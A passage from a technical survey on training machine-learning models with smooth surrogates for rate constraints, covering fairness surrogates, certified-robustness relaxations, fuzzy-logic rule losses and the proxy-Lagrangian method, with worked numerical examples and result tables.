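‖f_λ − f_λ′‖² ≤ 2B·|λ − λ′|/m

where R stays between −B and B, and m measures how strongly convex the objective is. To see why, note that f_λ beats f_λ′ on its own objective by at least (m/2)·‖f_λ − f_λ′‖², and f_λ′ beats f_λ on the other objective by at least as much. Adding the two inequalities cancels the loss and the penalty and leaves |λ − λ′| times a difference in R, which is at most 2B.

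Second, a small change in the model changes scores only slightly, so it can flip decisions only for people close to the threshold. If the population has a smooth distribution and a negligible share of it sits exactly at the threshold, the share of people whose decisions flip shrinks to zero as the change does. The acceptance rates and the difference between them therefore change continuously.

To find λ, the user trains the model at λ = 0 and λ = 1 and checks that the true differences have opposite signs. If the signs are the same, the user has to try a different range or a different R. Otherwise, the user trains at the midpoint, counts acceptances, and keeps the half that still contains the change of sign. Lohaus and colleagues repeat the halving ten times, which narrows λ to within about 0.001. For R, they use the hinge bounds proposed by Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019). As the previous section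 explained, this pair has no solution at useful limits when training imposes both as constraints. Here, one bound only has to push the model far enough to reverse the sign of the true difference, and any convex approximation that does so would work.

The theorem assumes strong convexity, so it doesn't cover neural networks. It also applies to the population, whereas the search uses a sample, where the true difference again changes in steps and can skip over zero. CelebA doesn't meet the theorem's conditions either, because yes-or-no features don't have a smooth distribution. The search still brought the difference close to zero on CelebA, presumably because 38 such features allow so many combinations that few people cross the threshold together.

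Continuity also doesn't guarantee an accurate model. A second theorem gives conditions under which a fair and accurate classifier exists, but it doesn't show that the search will find it. Roughly, the conditions are that people with the same label must resemble each other more than people with different labels do, by a margin that doesn't depend on their group.

Lohaus and colleagues compared the methods over ten repetitions on each dataset. The table shows average test results for the RBF kernel, using Zafar's version of the linear constraint with its limit set to zero.

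| Dataset | True difference: no constraint | Linear constraint | SearchFair | Surrogate: linear constraint | SearchFair | Error: no constraint | SearchFair | Same answer for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Adult | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Dutch census | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
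| COMPAS | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| German credit | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

CelebA is the clearest case against the linear surrogate. One model has a surrogate value of 0.02 and a true difference of 0.17, while another has a surrogate value of 0.38 and a true difference of 0.01, so choosing the model with the lower surrogate value would select the less fair one.

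SearchFair works well on CelebA and the Dutch census data, where it removes nearly all of the demographic parity difference while losing a few points of accuracy. On Adult and on Communities and Crime, its fair models are no better, or barely better, than a model that gives everyone the same answer, which satisfies demographic parity perfectly but is useless. This may partly reflect a real conflict between parity and accuracy on those datasets, since a non-convex method from Cotter and colleagues reached similar differences at similar error rates.

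The guarantee can also fail on new data. The same experiments tested equality of opportunity, which requires equal acceptance rates across groups among people whose true label is positive. On Communities and Crime, SearchFair with the rbf kernel had an average test gap of 0.30, no better than the linear constraint. Overfitting is the likely cause, because the dataset has only 1,500 training examples and this gap depends only on the positive ones.

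The comparison is also uneven, because SearchFair counts acceptances to choose λ, whereas the settings for the linear constraint were chosen for accuracy. When Lohaus and colleagues chose those settings by measured fairness instead, the older methods caught up on most datasets, although they still failed on CelebA with the linear kernel. Lohaus and colleagues object that one then can't tell whether the relaxation or the choice of settings produced the fairness. That may not matter to someone who only needs a fair classifier. But the result suggests that much of SearchFair's advantage comes from checking the true rates, which users of other surrogates can also do.

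### Which people create the surrogate gap

Yao and colleagues, in work first posted in 2023, trace the surrogate gap to individual people. With φ again standing for the surrogate, subtracting the surrogate difference from the true difference, group by group, gives

true difference − surrogate difference = (average of 1[z > 0] − φ(z) in A) − (average of 1[z > 0] − φ(z) in B)

This identity holds for any model, dataset and surrogate. Training on the surrogate shrinks the surrogate difference, but nothing in the objective shrinks the right side.

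On the ten scores with φ(z) = z, the four members of A with scores of 0.5 each contribute 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to their group's total. The four members of B with scores of −0.5 each contribute 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5 to theirs, so these contributions cancel out. The entire surrogate gap of 0.6 therefore comes from the other two people. The member of A at −2 contributes 2/5 = 0.4, and the member of B at 2 contributes −(1 − 2)/5 = 0.2.

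With an unbounded surrogate, there is no fixed limit on how much one person can contribute. Raising one person's score from 0 to 100 in a group of 1,000 shifts the linear difference by 0.1, as much as changing 100 decisions would shift the true difference. With an ordinary sigmoid, the same increase in score would shift the difference by no more than 0.0005.

Yao and colleagues looked for people with unusually large scores, or "large margin points", in box plots of test-set scores from logistic classifiers. These points made up 7.61% of the data on Adult, 5.12% on COMPAS and 0.82% on Bank Marketing, a dataset about which clients will take up a term deposit. Almost all were on the accepted side, so a group's average score depended heavily on how confidently the model accepted a few of its members. The percentages alone don't show how much of the surrogate gap these people caused, since a box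 plot only identifies scores that are unusual relative to the others, but the identity shows how they could contribute to it.

### A bounded surrogate and a correction factor

Their first proposal, which they call the general sigmoid, is σ(wz), the adjustable sigmoid from the previous section. They claim that if every person's σ(w|z|) is within γ of 1 and the surrogate difference is at most ε in size, the true difference is at most ½ε + γ. This bound is wrong for σ(wz). On the ten scores at steepness 10, ε is 0.589 and γ is 0.007, so the bound would be about 0.30, but the true difference is 0.60. The bound would be correct for a sigmoid stretched to run from −1 to 1, because a changed decision would then move the surrogate by 2 instead of 1. For σ(wz), the correct bound is ε + 2γ, as before.

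The error affects anyone who uses the formula to certify a model, but the experiments don't depend on the formula. Yao and colleagues trained linear classifiers on Adult (48,842 people), Bank Marketing (41,188) and COMPAS (5,278), using 70% of each dataset for training and 25% for testing. The general sigmoid gave fairer classifiers than the linear, hinge and log-sigmoid surrogates, with comparable accuracy and less variation between runs. The lower variation is useful because Friedler and colleagues had found in 2019 that results from the covariance constraint were unstable.

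The second proposal, the balanced surrogate, attacks the gap directly. It multiplies group B's average by a factor k, chosen so that the surrogate difference equals the true one for the current model:

k = (average of φ in A − true difference)/(average of φ in B)

For the hinge on the ten scores, k = (1.2 − 0.6)/1.0 = 0.6, and the corrected surrogate difference is 1.2 − 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6, which matches the true difference. The procedure then retrains the model with this k, computes a new k, blends it with the old one to avoid oscillation, and repeats until k settles. If k settles, a small corrected surrogate difference means a small true difference on the training data.

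It may not settle, however, and k is sometimes unusable. With the linear surrogate on the ten scores, B's average is 0, so the formula divides by zero. With the ordinary sigmoid, k is about −0.16. Yao and colleagues drop the correction whenever k is not positive by resetting k to 1. In their experiments, the method made classifiers trained with unbounded surrogates fairer, but sometimes made those trained with bounded surrogates slightly less fair. They suggest that once the surrogate gap is small, eliminating it on the training sample does not necessarily improve fairness in the population.

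A difference of a percentage point or two between surrogates on a single split could be chance, because the test sets are small or have groups of very unequal size. Only 1,978 of the Bank Marketing clients belong to the smaller group. Yao and colleagues prove that the variance of a measured parity difference is at most ¼(1/N_A + 1/N_B), where N_A and N_B are the numbers of people in each group. If the test set is a quarter of the data, this bound allows a standard deviation of up to 2.3 percentage points on Bank Marketing and 2.8 on COMPAS. Yao and colleagues also found that evening out the group sizes in the training data made classifiers fairer but sometimes less accurate.

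### Later work, and what a poor surrogate can still do

Later papers support the warning about the linear surrogate. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) attributes the weakness of older convex proxies to the same feature: their penalties and rewards grow with a prediction's distance from zero. Its relaxation follows the true objective more closely and gave better results on new data. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) still penalises differences in average scores because they are easy to optimise, but states that equal averages don't imply equal decision rates and that lowering the penalty may not lower the true gap.

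The linear surrogate sometimes helps. With the linear kernel, Lohaus and colleagues found that Zafar's constraint reduced the true difference from 0.17 to 0.03 on the Dutch census data, while the error rate rose from 19% to 23%. On Communities and Crime, the difference fell from 0.65 to 0.15. One possible reason, based on Song and colleagues' result about penalties, is that a surrogate can give the wrong size for a gap and still push decisions in the right direction. It is therefore reasonable to try the linear surrogate on a simple model, as long as someone then measures the gap by counting the model's actual decisions.

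Most of this evidence comes from linear or kernel classifiers and small tables of census, credit and crime records. Even for CelebA, these comparisons used a list of attributes instead of the images. Deep networks have a further problem that counting their decisions does not reveal. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) examined ResNet50 image classifiers trained to detect smiling in CelebA photographs, with a penalty for violating demographic parity between men and women. The more strongly training enforced parity, the more accurately the network's internal representation predicted a person's gender. Such a network can narrow the gap in acceptance rates by treating men and women differently, which may legally count as disparate treatment even when the parity difference is zero.

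## Is a tighter relaxation better to train with?

The tightest surrogate available is often not the best one to train with. A tighter surrogate lies closer to the indicator and so leaves a smaller surrogate gap, but training also needs a usable slope. The indicator itself has no gap, but gradient descent cannot train on it because it lacks such a slope.

### Steepness and gradient size

The slope of the adjustable sigmoid σ(wz) at score z is w·σ(wz)·(1 − σ(wz)). For the scores that occur in the ten-score example, and for a score exactly at the threshold, it takes these values:

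| Score | Steepness 1 | Steepness 3 | Steepness 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 or −0.5 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 2 or −2 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.00000002 |

At steepness 10 the surrogate difference is nearly right, but the eight people at ±0.5 contribute little to the gradient and the two at ±2 contribute practically nothing. The steepness w that gives the largest slope depends on a person's distance d from the threshold. It is about 1.54/d, or about 3 for the people at ±0.5 and about 0.8 for those at ±2.

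A common response is to steepen the sigmoid gradually. Training starts with a low steepness w, so that even people far from the threshold affect the gradient, and raises w in stages until the surrogate is close to the true rate. In the late stages, only people near the threshold affect the gradient, so the early stages have to bring the model close to a good solution.

A large dataset reduces the problem. The area under the slope curve is 1 at any steepness, so if the scores are spread smoothly, the average slope approaches the density of people at the threshold instead of zero as steepness increases. But fewer people then account for most of the slope. With scores spread evenly between −2 and 2, about 15% of people supply 90% of the total slope at steepness 10, and about 3% do at steepness 50, which is about two people in a batch of 64. The gradient is still right on average, but it is very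 noisy.

Randomising the decisions also removes the surrogate gap. If a bank accepts each applicant with probability σ(z), its expected acceptance rate is exactly the average of the ordinary sigmoid. Buyl and colleagues interpret the model's probabilities this way in *fairret*, but warn that people may not want random decisions and may apply a hard threshold anyway. They also measured fairness on the model's probabilities, so their results don't show how fair the thresholded decisions would be.

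Those results do show that a smooth surrogate can be hard to train on for reasons unrelated to the indicator. Buyl and colleagues trained neural networks on four tabular datasets, with ten random splits of each, and compared two kinds of penalty. One penalises the violation directly, which moves all the scores in a group in the same direction by similar amounts. The other finds the nearest set of scores that satisfies the constraint and penalises the distance to it. Both worked for demographic parity and equality of opportunity, but the distance penalty reduced predictive performance less.

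Both struggled with predictive parity, which compares precision across groups, and with treatment equality, which compares the ratio of false negatives to false positives. In these two definitions, the denominator of a ratio depends on the model's predictions. The distance penalty made both fairness and predictive performance worse in most cases. Overfitting explains part of the failure, since the direct penalty reduced violations more consistently on the training data than on the test data.

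### Unbounded surrogates in deep networks

In 2021, Bendekgey and Sudderth, in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, identified a failure that has little to do with tightness near the threshold. They studied the objective

loss + λ·(surrogate average in A − surrogate average in B)

for a model that favours group A. If the surrogate keeps sloping however extreme the scores become, this objective may have no minimum.

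Suppose 6% of group A and 1% of group B work in protective services, and 1% of all people both work there and have a positive label. Lowering the model's weight on that occupation by 1 reduces the linear difference by 0.05 and raises the average logistic loss by at most 0.01. Once the penalty coefficient λ exceeds 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, lowering the weight always reduces the penalized loss, so training pushes the weight toward minus infinity. The penalty that Song and colleagues analysed fails in the same way when its coefficient exceeds the safe limit.

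On the Adult data, Bendekgey and Sudderth found a threshold of about 0.066, caused by the protective services occupation. The failure barely affects accuracy because only 4% of the people in the data have that job, but the model's predicted probabilities for them become absurd.

A single data point can greatly reduce the accuracy of a classifier trained with a linear penalty. Bendekgey and Sudderth trained one classifier with a linear penalty and another with a log-sigmoid penalty on an artificial dataset, and each reached 74% accuracy with a parity difference of 0.03. They then added one point with extreme features, which the unconstrained model already classified correctly. The linear version's accuracy fell to 53% at the same parity difference, while the log-sigmoid version did not change.

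Deep networks make this worse because they learn their own features, and training can create a feature for which the threshold on λ is very low. Bendekgey and Sudderth trained an image network from scratch to detect smiling in CelebA photographs. With the linear surrogate, its mean log-likelihood became about 1,000 times worse than with the alternatives, almost as soon as they applied the penalty. The damage was milder for Faces of the World photographs and Yelp reviews, where they started from pre-trained networks. They suspect that pre-training protects the model, but they did not test this separately.

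They propose three replacements. The simplest is a difference of log-sigmoids. When the goal is equal false-positive rates, this penalty has the same form as the logistic loss, so adding it only reweights the examples. People with negative labels get a weight of 1 + λ/p_A in group A and 1 − λ/p_B in group B, where p_A and p_B are the fractions of the whole dataset who have negative labels and belong to groups A and B, respectively. For λ up to p_B, no weight is negative, so the objective is bounded below.

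The function max(0, z) has the same slopes as the log-sigmoid at both extremes, and in theory it has the same protection. But in the experiments, max(0, z) diverged at large λ and the log-sigmoid never did. Training on surrogates with corners also took about ten times longer to converge. Smoothness affected training in ways that neither tightness nor behaviour at the extremes explains.

The second replacement comes with a guarantee. Bendekgey and Sudderth rewrite the parity difference as

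(acceptance rate in A) + (rejection rate in B) − 1

and replace both rates with the rescaled log-sigmoid, φ(z) = ln(1 + e^z)/ln 2. Since φ is a majorizer, the result can never be below the true difference. On the ten scores it is 1.32, against a true difference of 0.6.

This bound is nearly useless as a constraint. Any convex majorizer satisfies φ(z) + φ(−z) ≥ 2, so two groups with identical scores produce a surrogate of at least 1. Holding the surrogate below 0.05 would force the model to score group A well below group B. Bendekgey and Sudderth avoid the problem by ignoring the surrogate's value and raising λ until the gap in actual decisions is within tolerance. The bound still helps them by keeping the penalty from going to minus infinity.

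The third replacement is the ordinary sigmoid, which also cannot diverge because it is flat at both ends. Because 2σ(z) is a majorizer, the true difference is at most 1 plus twice the sigmoid difference. This bound is uninformative whenever the sigmoid difference is zero or more.

In the image and text experiments, the log-sigmoid difference gave good accuracy and stable training, despite having the weakest guarantee. The log-sigmoid sum, which has a guaranteed bound, gave poorer likelihoods, perhaps because it penalises confident predictions. The sigmoid was slightly less accurate on the large datasets, which Bendekgey and Sudderth attribute to extra local optima. Training networks with any of the three worked better than using a convex model. On Faces of the World, the kernel version of SearchFair was much less accurate than the networks.

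### Steep surrogates as hard constraints

Bendekgey and Sudderth could use loose surrogates because they adjusted λ by counting decisions. Khatti and colleagues wanted to set a limit once and have training meet it, which requires the surrogate to be close to the true value. Their limit requires the lower acceptance rate to be at least δ times the higher one. They impose it on the smoothed ramp or on the sigmoid, with no penalty weight to tune.

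Their theorem is about differences between rates, but a similar argument covers the ratio. If every person's surrogate value is within γ of 0 or 1 and the surrogate averages satisfy the limit, then δ times one group's true rate exceeds the other's by at most (1 + δ)γ. With δ = 0.8 and γ = 0.01, the excess is at most 0.018. Borderline cases weaken this bound too, because they require a larger γ.

The optimiser is a form of sequential quadratic programming. At each step it approximates the loss with a quadratic function and each constraint with a linear one, and chooses the change d in the parameters that minimises

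g·d + ½·d·H·d subject to c + ∇c·d ≤ 0

where g is the gradient of the loss, H is a positive definite matrix that controls the size of the step, c is the constraint's current value and ∇c is its gradient. With only a few constraints, the algorithm can find d by trying each possible set of binding ones.

Khatti and colleagues tested a small neural network on the Adult dataset and a linear model on law school records. With unscaled surrogates, the smoothed ramp almost achieved the ratio they asked for, and the sigmoid fell well short. When they multiplied the scores by 50 before applying either function, both matched the requested ratio closely, so tightness clearly helped here. They could also restrict the ratio by limiting Zafar's covariance, but only by trial and error. They tested no other convex or unbounded surrogate, so the comparison is narrower than their general argument against such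 surrogates.

The steep slope caused no reported trouble, which is surprising given the table above. One likely reason is that the optimiser compensates for a weak gradient, unlike ordinary gradient descent. When ∇c is small, the linear constraint requires a longer step. Another is that the main experiments used all the training data at every step (26,048 people for Adult), so some people were probably always near the threshold. Khatti and colleagues also report good results with batches.

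The smoothed ramp was the slowest to train with, averaging 380 minutes per Adult run on a laptop, compared with 217 for the sigmoid and 149 for the covariance. A tight surrogate can enforce a limit precisely, but it can't make the limit compatible with a useful model. Accuracy on Adult held up under a single constraint, at 81.4% with a required ratio of 0.8. Adding a second fairness constraint lowered it to 75.7%, while a model that predicts a low income for everybody scores 75.6%.

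### Certified robustness, where looser bounds trained better networks

The clearest evidence against preferring tighter relaxations comes from training image classifiers to resist tampering. A classifier is robust at an image if no change of up to ε per pixel alters its answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and at which a verifier can prove it robust, so it too is a rate. Ideally, training would minimise the worst loss over all permitted changes to each image. Computing that loss exactly is NP-complete, so certified training minimises an upper bound on it, similar to a majorizer.

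Interval bound propagation gives the crudest bound. It computes the lowest and highest value each neuron could take, layer by layer, and ignores how the neurons' values are related. Tighter methods, such as CROWN and DeepZ, track how each neuron depends on the input.

In theory, tighter should be better. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, prove that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best network it can certify is at least as robust. The proof is short, since any image that the looser method certifies, the tighter one certifies too. They then trained the same convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3 and each of five relaxations:

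| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified images | Bound jumps? | Highly sensitive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | No | No |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | Yes | No |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | Yes | Yes |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | No | Yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Yes | Yes |

The tightness score measures how many images each method certifies on an ordinary network, over a range of ε values. Intervals also did best on CIFAR-10 (29.0%, against 24.3% for the next best) and lost only one comparison, by 0.7 points on a set of clothing images. Since hBox is strictly tighter than intervals, its lower result must come from the optimisation.

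Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the bounds, discontinuity and sensitivity. A network with two neurons shows the discontinuity. Both neurons compute max(0, x + w), where the input x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight. The output is the difference between the two neurons, so it is always 0. For w between −1 and 1, intervals treat the neurons as unrelated numbers between 0 and 1 + w, so the lower bound on the output is −(1 + w). The bound reaches −2 at w = 1 and stays there for larger w.

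For w below 1, hBox gives the same bound. At w = 1 it switches to an exact formula, and the bound jumps from −2 to 0. Suppose training tries to raise this lower bound from w = 0.9, where it is −1.9. Increasing w to 1 would raise the bound to 0, but the bound falls as w approaches 1, so the gradient moves w away from the tighter relaxation's better solution.

Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. When the first layer's weights shift along a line, interval bounds are piecewise linear, while the bounds from CROWN and DeepZ are ratios of polynomials whose degree can grow very quickly with depth. For a network with three linear layers separated by two activation layers, each 100 neurons wide, the degree could reach 60,000. Such functions tend to have many local optima where gradient descent can stop.

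Comparing five relaxations on two yes-or-no properties can't prove this account, so Jovanović and colleagues also varied the properties directly. They loosened the intervals by a fixed amount before each activation, either smoothly or with jumps. The versions with jumps were slightly tighter. At one level of loosening, the smooth version certified 80.0% of MNIST images, the version with few jumps 81.8%, and the version with the most jumps 57.0%. Tightness therefore helped when there were few jumps, but the harm from many jumps outweighed this benefit. They had less success repairing the tighter relaxations, because removing the jumps usually loosened the bounds or damaged another property.

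Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, recovered the benefit of tight bounds by smoothing the loss and leaving the bound alone. They replace the loss at parameters θ with its average over random changes to θ:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + noise), with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ

The average is continuous even where L jumps. Averaging an indicator in the same way gives an S-shaped curve. If σ is too small, the average still changes almost as abruptly as L does, and if σ is too large, the averaging erases the minimum that training is meant to find.

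One of their two methods estimates the gradient from loss values alone, by comparing pairs of opposite random changes. On a small MNIST network with ε = 0.1, ordinary gradient training certified 91.2% of images with intervals and 90.0% with DeepPoly, a relaxation equivalent to CROWN. With smoothing, DeepPoly did better, certifying 91.5% compared with 87.0% for intervals. The other method averages ordinary gradients at two perturbed points and is up to 40 times faster, but it does not provably recover the smoothed gradient when the loss jumps. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255 and a network of 1.25 million parameters, it certified 59.3% of images. The best interval-based method certified 56.4% on the same network.

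At the larger ε of 8/255, however, plain interval training did better in their small-network comparison, at 25.7% against 22.2%. Tight bounds also take too much computation for the biggest networks in this field. A network of 17.2 million parameters trained with an interval-based method reached 63.2% at the smaller ε. With a fixed amount of computation, a loose bound on a large network can be the better choice.

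Interval-based methods still led in 2026. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned four of them and found that researchers had under-tuned the older ones. One 2020 method gained nearly 6 percentage points of ordinary accuracy over its best published results. A gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the certified loss, much like gradual steepening, was crucial for the older methods, though later papers had dropped it as unnecessary. At ε = 8/255, they found little progress since interval training began. Like earlier researchers, they tuned on the test set in their main comparison, and they showed that this inflates results.

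The leading methods do not even train on a valid bound. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

α·(interval bound on the worst loss) + (1 − α)·(loss on the worst change an attack finds)

The interval term overestimates the worst loss and the attack term underestimates it, so their mixture guarantees nothing. A separate verifier with tighter bounds provides the guarantee afterwards, and this step is becoming the bottleneck. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark built from six networks trained with MTL-IBP, and a leading verifier had already failed on some of its cases despite a substantial computing budget.

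### Rules turned into losses

Some constraints are logical rules, such as "if a request is dangerous, refuse it". Suppose a model gives a probability a that a request is dangerous and a probability b that it should refuse. There are several ways to turn the rule into a smooth loss. Fuzzy logics replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Semantic loss (Xu et al., 2018) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds, treating a and b as independent probabilities. DL2 (Fischer et al., 2019) uses comparisons, so the rule becomes "if a is at least 0.5, then b is at least 0.5". It then turns comparisons into distances and "or" into multiplication.

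For a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, where the model breaks the rule, the translations give these losses and slopes:

| Translation | Loss | Value | Slope in a | Slope in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel fuzzy logic | 1 − b if a > b, otherwise 0 | 0.90 | 0 | −1 |
| Łukasiewicz fuzzy logic | max(0, a − b) | 0.50 | 1 | −1 |
| Semantic loss | −ln(1 − a(1 − b)) | 0.78 | 1.96 | −1.30 |
| DL2 | max(0, a − 0.5) · max(0, 0.5 − b) | 0.04 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

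Gradient descent lowers a when the slope for a is positive and raises b when the slope for b is negative. The Gödel version only raises the probability of refusal. DL2 pushes four times as strongly to lower a as to raise b, and lowering a satisfies the rule by making the model judge the request safe. A developer who wanted more refusals could end up with a model that is worse at recognising danger, even though the loss fell.

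DL2 also matches the thresholded rule most closely of the four, since its loss is zero exactly when the rule holds, except in the boundary case a = 0.5. But this precision weakens the gradient near the threshold. At a = 0.51 and b = 0.49, the model still breaks the rule, but both slopes have shrunk to 0.01 in size.

In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2022), van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen compared a large collection of fuzzy operators. They found that many, including some of the best known, were unsuitable for gradient-based training, and that implications often produced much larger gradients for one side of the rule than for the other. The biggest improvements over ordinary supervised training came from combinations of operators that do not obey the usual laws of logic.

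### When tightness is worth having

How tight a surrogate should be depends mainly on whether engineers check the real property after training. If they rely on a limit set on the surrogate, the surrogate has to be tight, or they will get a different ratio from the one they specified, as Khatti and colleagues did with the unscaled sigmoid. If they count the model's decisions or run a verifier, they can choose whichever surrogate works best in training.

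For a deep network with a fairness penalty, the first requirement is that the penalty be bounded below, as it is with bounded surrogates such as the sigmoid. In certified training, continuity and low sensitivity have mattered more than tightness, at least when the loss is not smoothed. For logical rules, it matters which part of the rule the gradient changes.

Majorizers are attractive when the training value itself has to serve as proof, because they never underestimate the quantity they replace. But the log-sigmoid difference and MTL-IBP are not valid bounds, and both did better than alternatives that are. It seems wiser to use the surrogate only for training and prove the constraint with a separate check.

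## Can training enforce the original constraint while taking gradients from a surrogate?

Training can largely enforce the original constraint while taking gradients from a surrogate, because only the model's update needs the constraint's gradient. The Lagrange multiplier's update needs only the size of the violation, which comes from counting decisions. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, therefore use a smoothed constraint to update the model and the original constraint to update the multiplier. They call a surrogate used only for the model's update a proxy, and the method the proxy-Lagrangian.

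### Two objectives instead of one

Suppose there are m constraints. Let vᵢ(θ) be the true violation of constraint i, meaning its rate minus its limit, and let ṽᵢ(θ) be the same quantity with a smooth proxy in place of the indicator. The method treats training as a game between two players, which are simply two update rules. The model player chooses the parameters θ to minimise

λ₀·loss(θ) + Σᵢ λᵢ·ṽᵢ(θ)

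and the weight player chooses the weights λ to maximise

Σᵢ λᵢ·vᵢ(θ)

The weights λ₀, λ₁, …, λₘ are nonnegative and add up to 1. Dividing the first objective by λ₀ shows that λᵢ/λ₀ acts as an ordinary multiplier.

A small example with an ordinary multiplier shows the effect. A chatbot may refuse at most 5% of 100 harmless requests. A positive score z means a refusal, the proxy is the hinge max(0, 1 + z), and the multiplier's step size is 0.5. Each row describes the model at a later stage of training than the row above it.

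| Refused, at score 0.5 | Answered | True rate | Hinge average | Multiplier change from true rate | Multiplier change from hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 at −0.5 | 0.20 | 0.700 | +0.075 | +0.325 |
| 8 | 92 at −0.8 | 0.08 | 0.304 | +0.015 | +0.127 |
| 5 | 95 at −0.9 | 0.05 | 0.170 | 0 | +0.060 |
| 4 | 96 at −0.9 | 0.04 | 0.156 | −0.005 | +0.053 |

At five refusals the model meets the cap, so a multiplier updated using the true rate stops rising. A multiplier updated using the hinge average keeps rising, because that average is still more than three times the limit. Training then continues to reduce refusals that the cap allows and gives less weight to everything else the model should learn.

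The full algorithm uses a more elaborate update for the weights:

1. Start with a square matrix M that has m + 1 rows and columns and 1/(m + 1) in every entry.
2. Find the weights λ that M leaves unchanged, so that Mλ = λ.
3. Measure the true violations of the current model, and take a gradient step on θ to lower the model player's objective.
4. Multiply the entry in row i and column j of M by exp(η·vᵢ·λⱼ), where η is a step size and v₀ = 0. Rescale each column so that it adds up to 1.
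5. Save the model and the weights, and return to step 2.

With one constraint and η = 1, a true violation of 0.15 raises the constraint's weight from 0.5 to 0.519 in the first round, and a violation of zero leaves it at 0.5. The update uses a matrix to control swap regret, which is the amount the weight player could have gained by following a rule such as "whenever I put weight on constraint 1, put it on constraint 2 instead". Simpler updates control only the gain from switching to one fixed set of weights.

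### What the game guarantees

With an ordinary Lagrangian, both players act on the same function, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The proxy-Lagrangian gives them different functions, so the game is not zero-sum and both can gain at once. In the last row of the table, for example, lowering the multiplier λ raises λ × (−0.01), which the weight player maximizes, and lowers loss + λ × 0.106, which the model player minimizes.

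This makes the game harder to solve. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, but finding one in a game that is not zero-sum is PPAD-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method. The algorithm is designed to find a weaker solution, which Cotter and colleagues later named a semi-coarse correlated equilibrium. It is a collection of saved models and weights in which the model player could gain at most ε_θ on average by switching to any single model, and the weight player at most ε_λ on average by following any swapping rule.

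That is enough for a theorem. Draw one of the saved models at random, with probability proportional to its λ₀, and let λ̄₀ be the average of λ₀ over training. Then

average true violation of each constraint ≤ ε_λ/λ̄₀

average loss ≤ L̃ + (ε_θ + ε_λ)/λ̄₀

where L̃ is the lowest loss of any model that satisfies the proxy constraints. If the loss and the proxies are convex, both errors shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T steps, even though the true constraints are not convex. For neural networks the proof needs an oracle that finds a nearly optimal model for any given weights. Engineers use gradient descent instead and give up the guarantee.

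The bound on violations applies to the true rates, but the bound on loss compares the result only with models that satisfy the stricter proxies. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the guarantee no better than the one for using the surrogate in both updates. They still expect the method to do better in practice, because more models satisfy the true constraints than the proxies.

The theorem's guarantee also depends on λ̄₀ staying away from zero. If some model satisfies every proxy with a margin of γ, and the loss varies by at most B, then λ̄₀ is at least (γ − ε_θ − ε_λ)/(γ + B). With γ = 0.1, B = 1 and negligible errors, λ̄₀ is at least about 1/11, so the theorem multiplies the errors by at most about 11.

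Such a model may not exist. Hinge bounds on a parity difference have no solution at useful limits, and the same problem affects the experiment on the Adult income data in the original paper. Its constraints require each group's acceptance rate, among people with positive labels, to be at least 95% of the overall rate for such people. If the proxy is a hinge upper bound, as the theorem requires, its value for one group is

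0.95 · (average of max(0, 1 + z) overall) − (average of min(z, 1) in the group)

For every score z, 0.95·max(0, 1 + z) − min(z, 1) is at least 0.9. The average over men and women is therefore also at least 0.9, so at least one of the two proxy constraints is always violated by a large amount. Because no model satisfies both proxy constraints, L̃ does not exist and the bound on loss gives no guarantee. The bound on true violations still holds because its proof doesn't use the proxies, but without the margin λ̄₀ could fall toward zero, so an engineer may want to monitor λ₀ during training.

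### Why the solution is a random mixture

The toy problem from the first section was to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, and no fixed multiplier leads to its answer of 30°. Choosing 0° or 90° by a coin toss satisfies the limit on average, with a mean sine of 0.5. The mean cosine is also 0.5, which is lower than the 0.87 at 30°. But half the time the sine is 1, twice the limit. Mixtures solve non-convex problems by letting slack in some draws offset violations in others.

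A mixture of every model saved during training would be too unwieldy to deploy, so Cotter and colleagues reduce it to a few models. They measure each saved model's loss and true constraint violations, then solve a linear program for the mixing probabilities that minimise average loss while keeping average violations within tolerance. At least one optimal solution uses no more than m + 1 models, where m is the number of constraints, so two models are enough for a single constraint. Suppose one model refuses 8% of harmless requests and has a loss of 0.10, and another refuses 2% and has a loss of 0.14. Using each half the time meets a 5% cap on these refusals with an average loss of 0.12.

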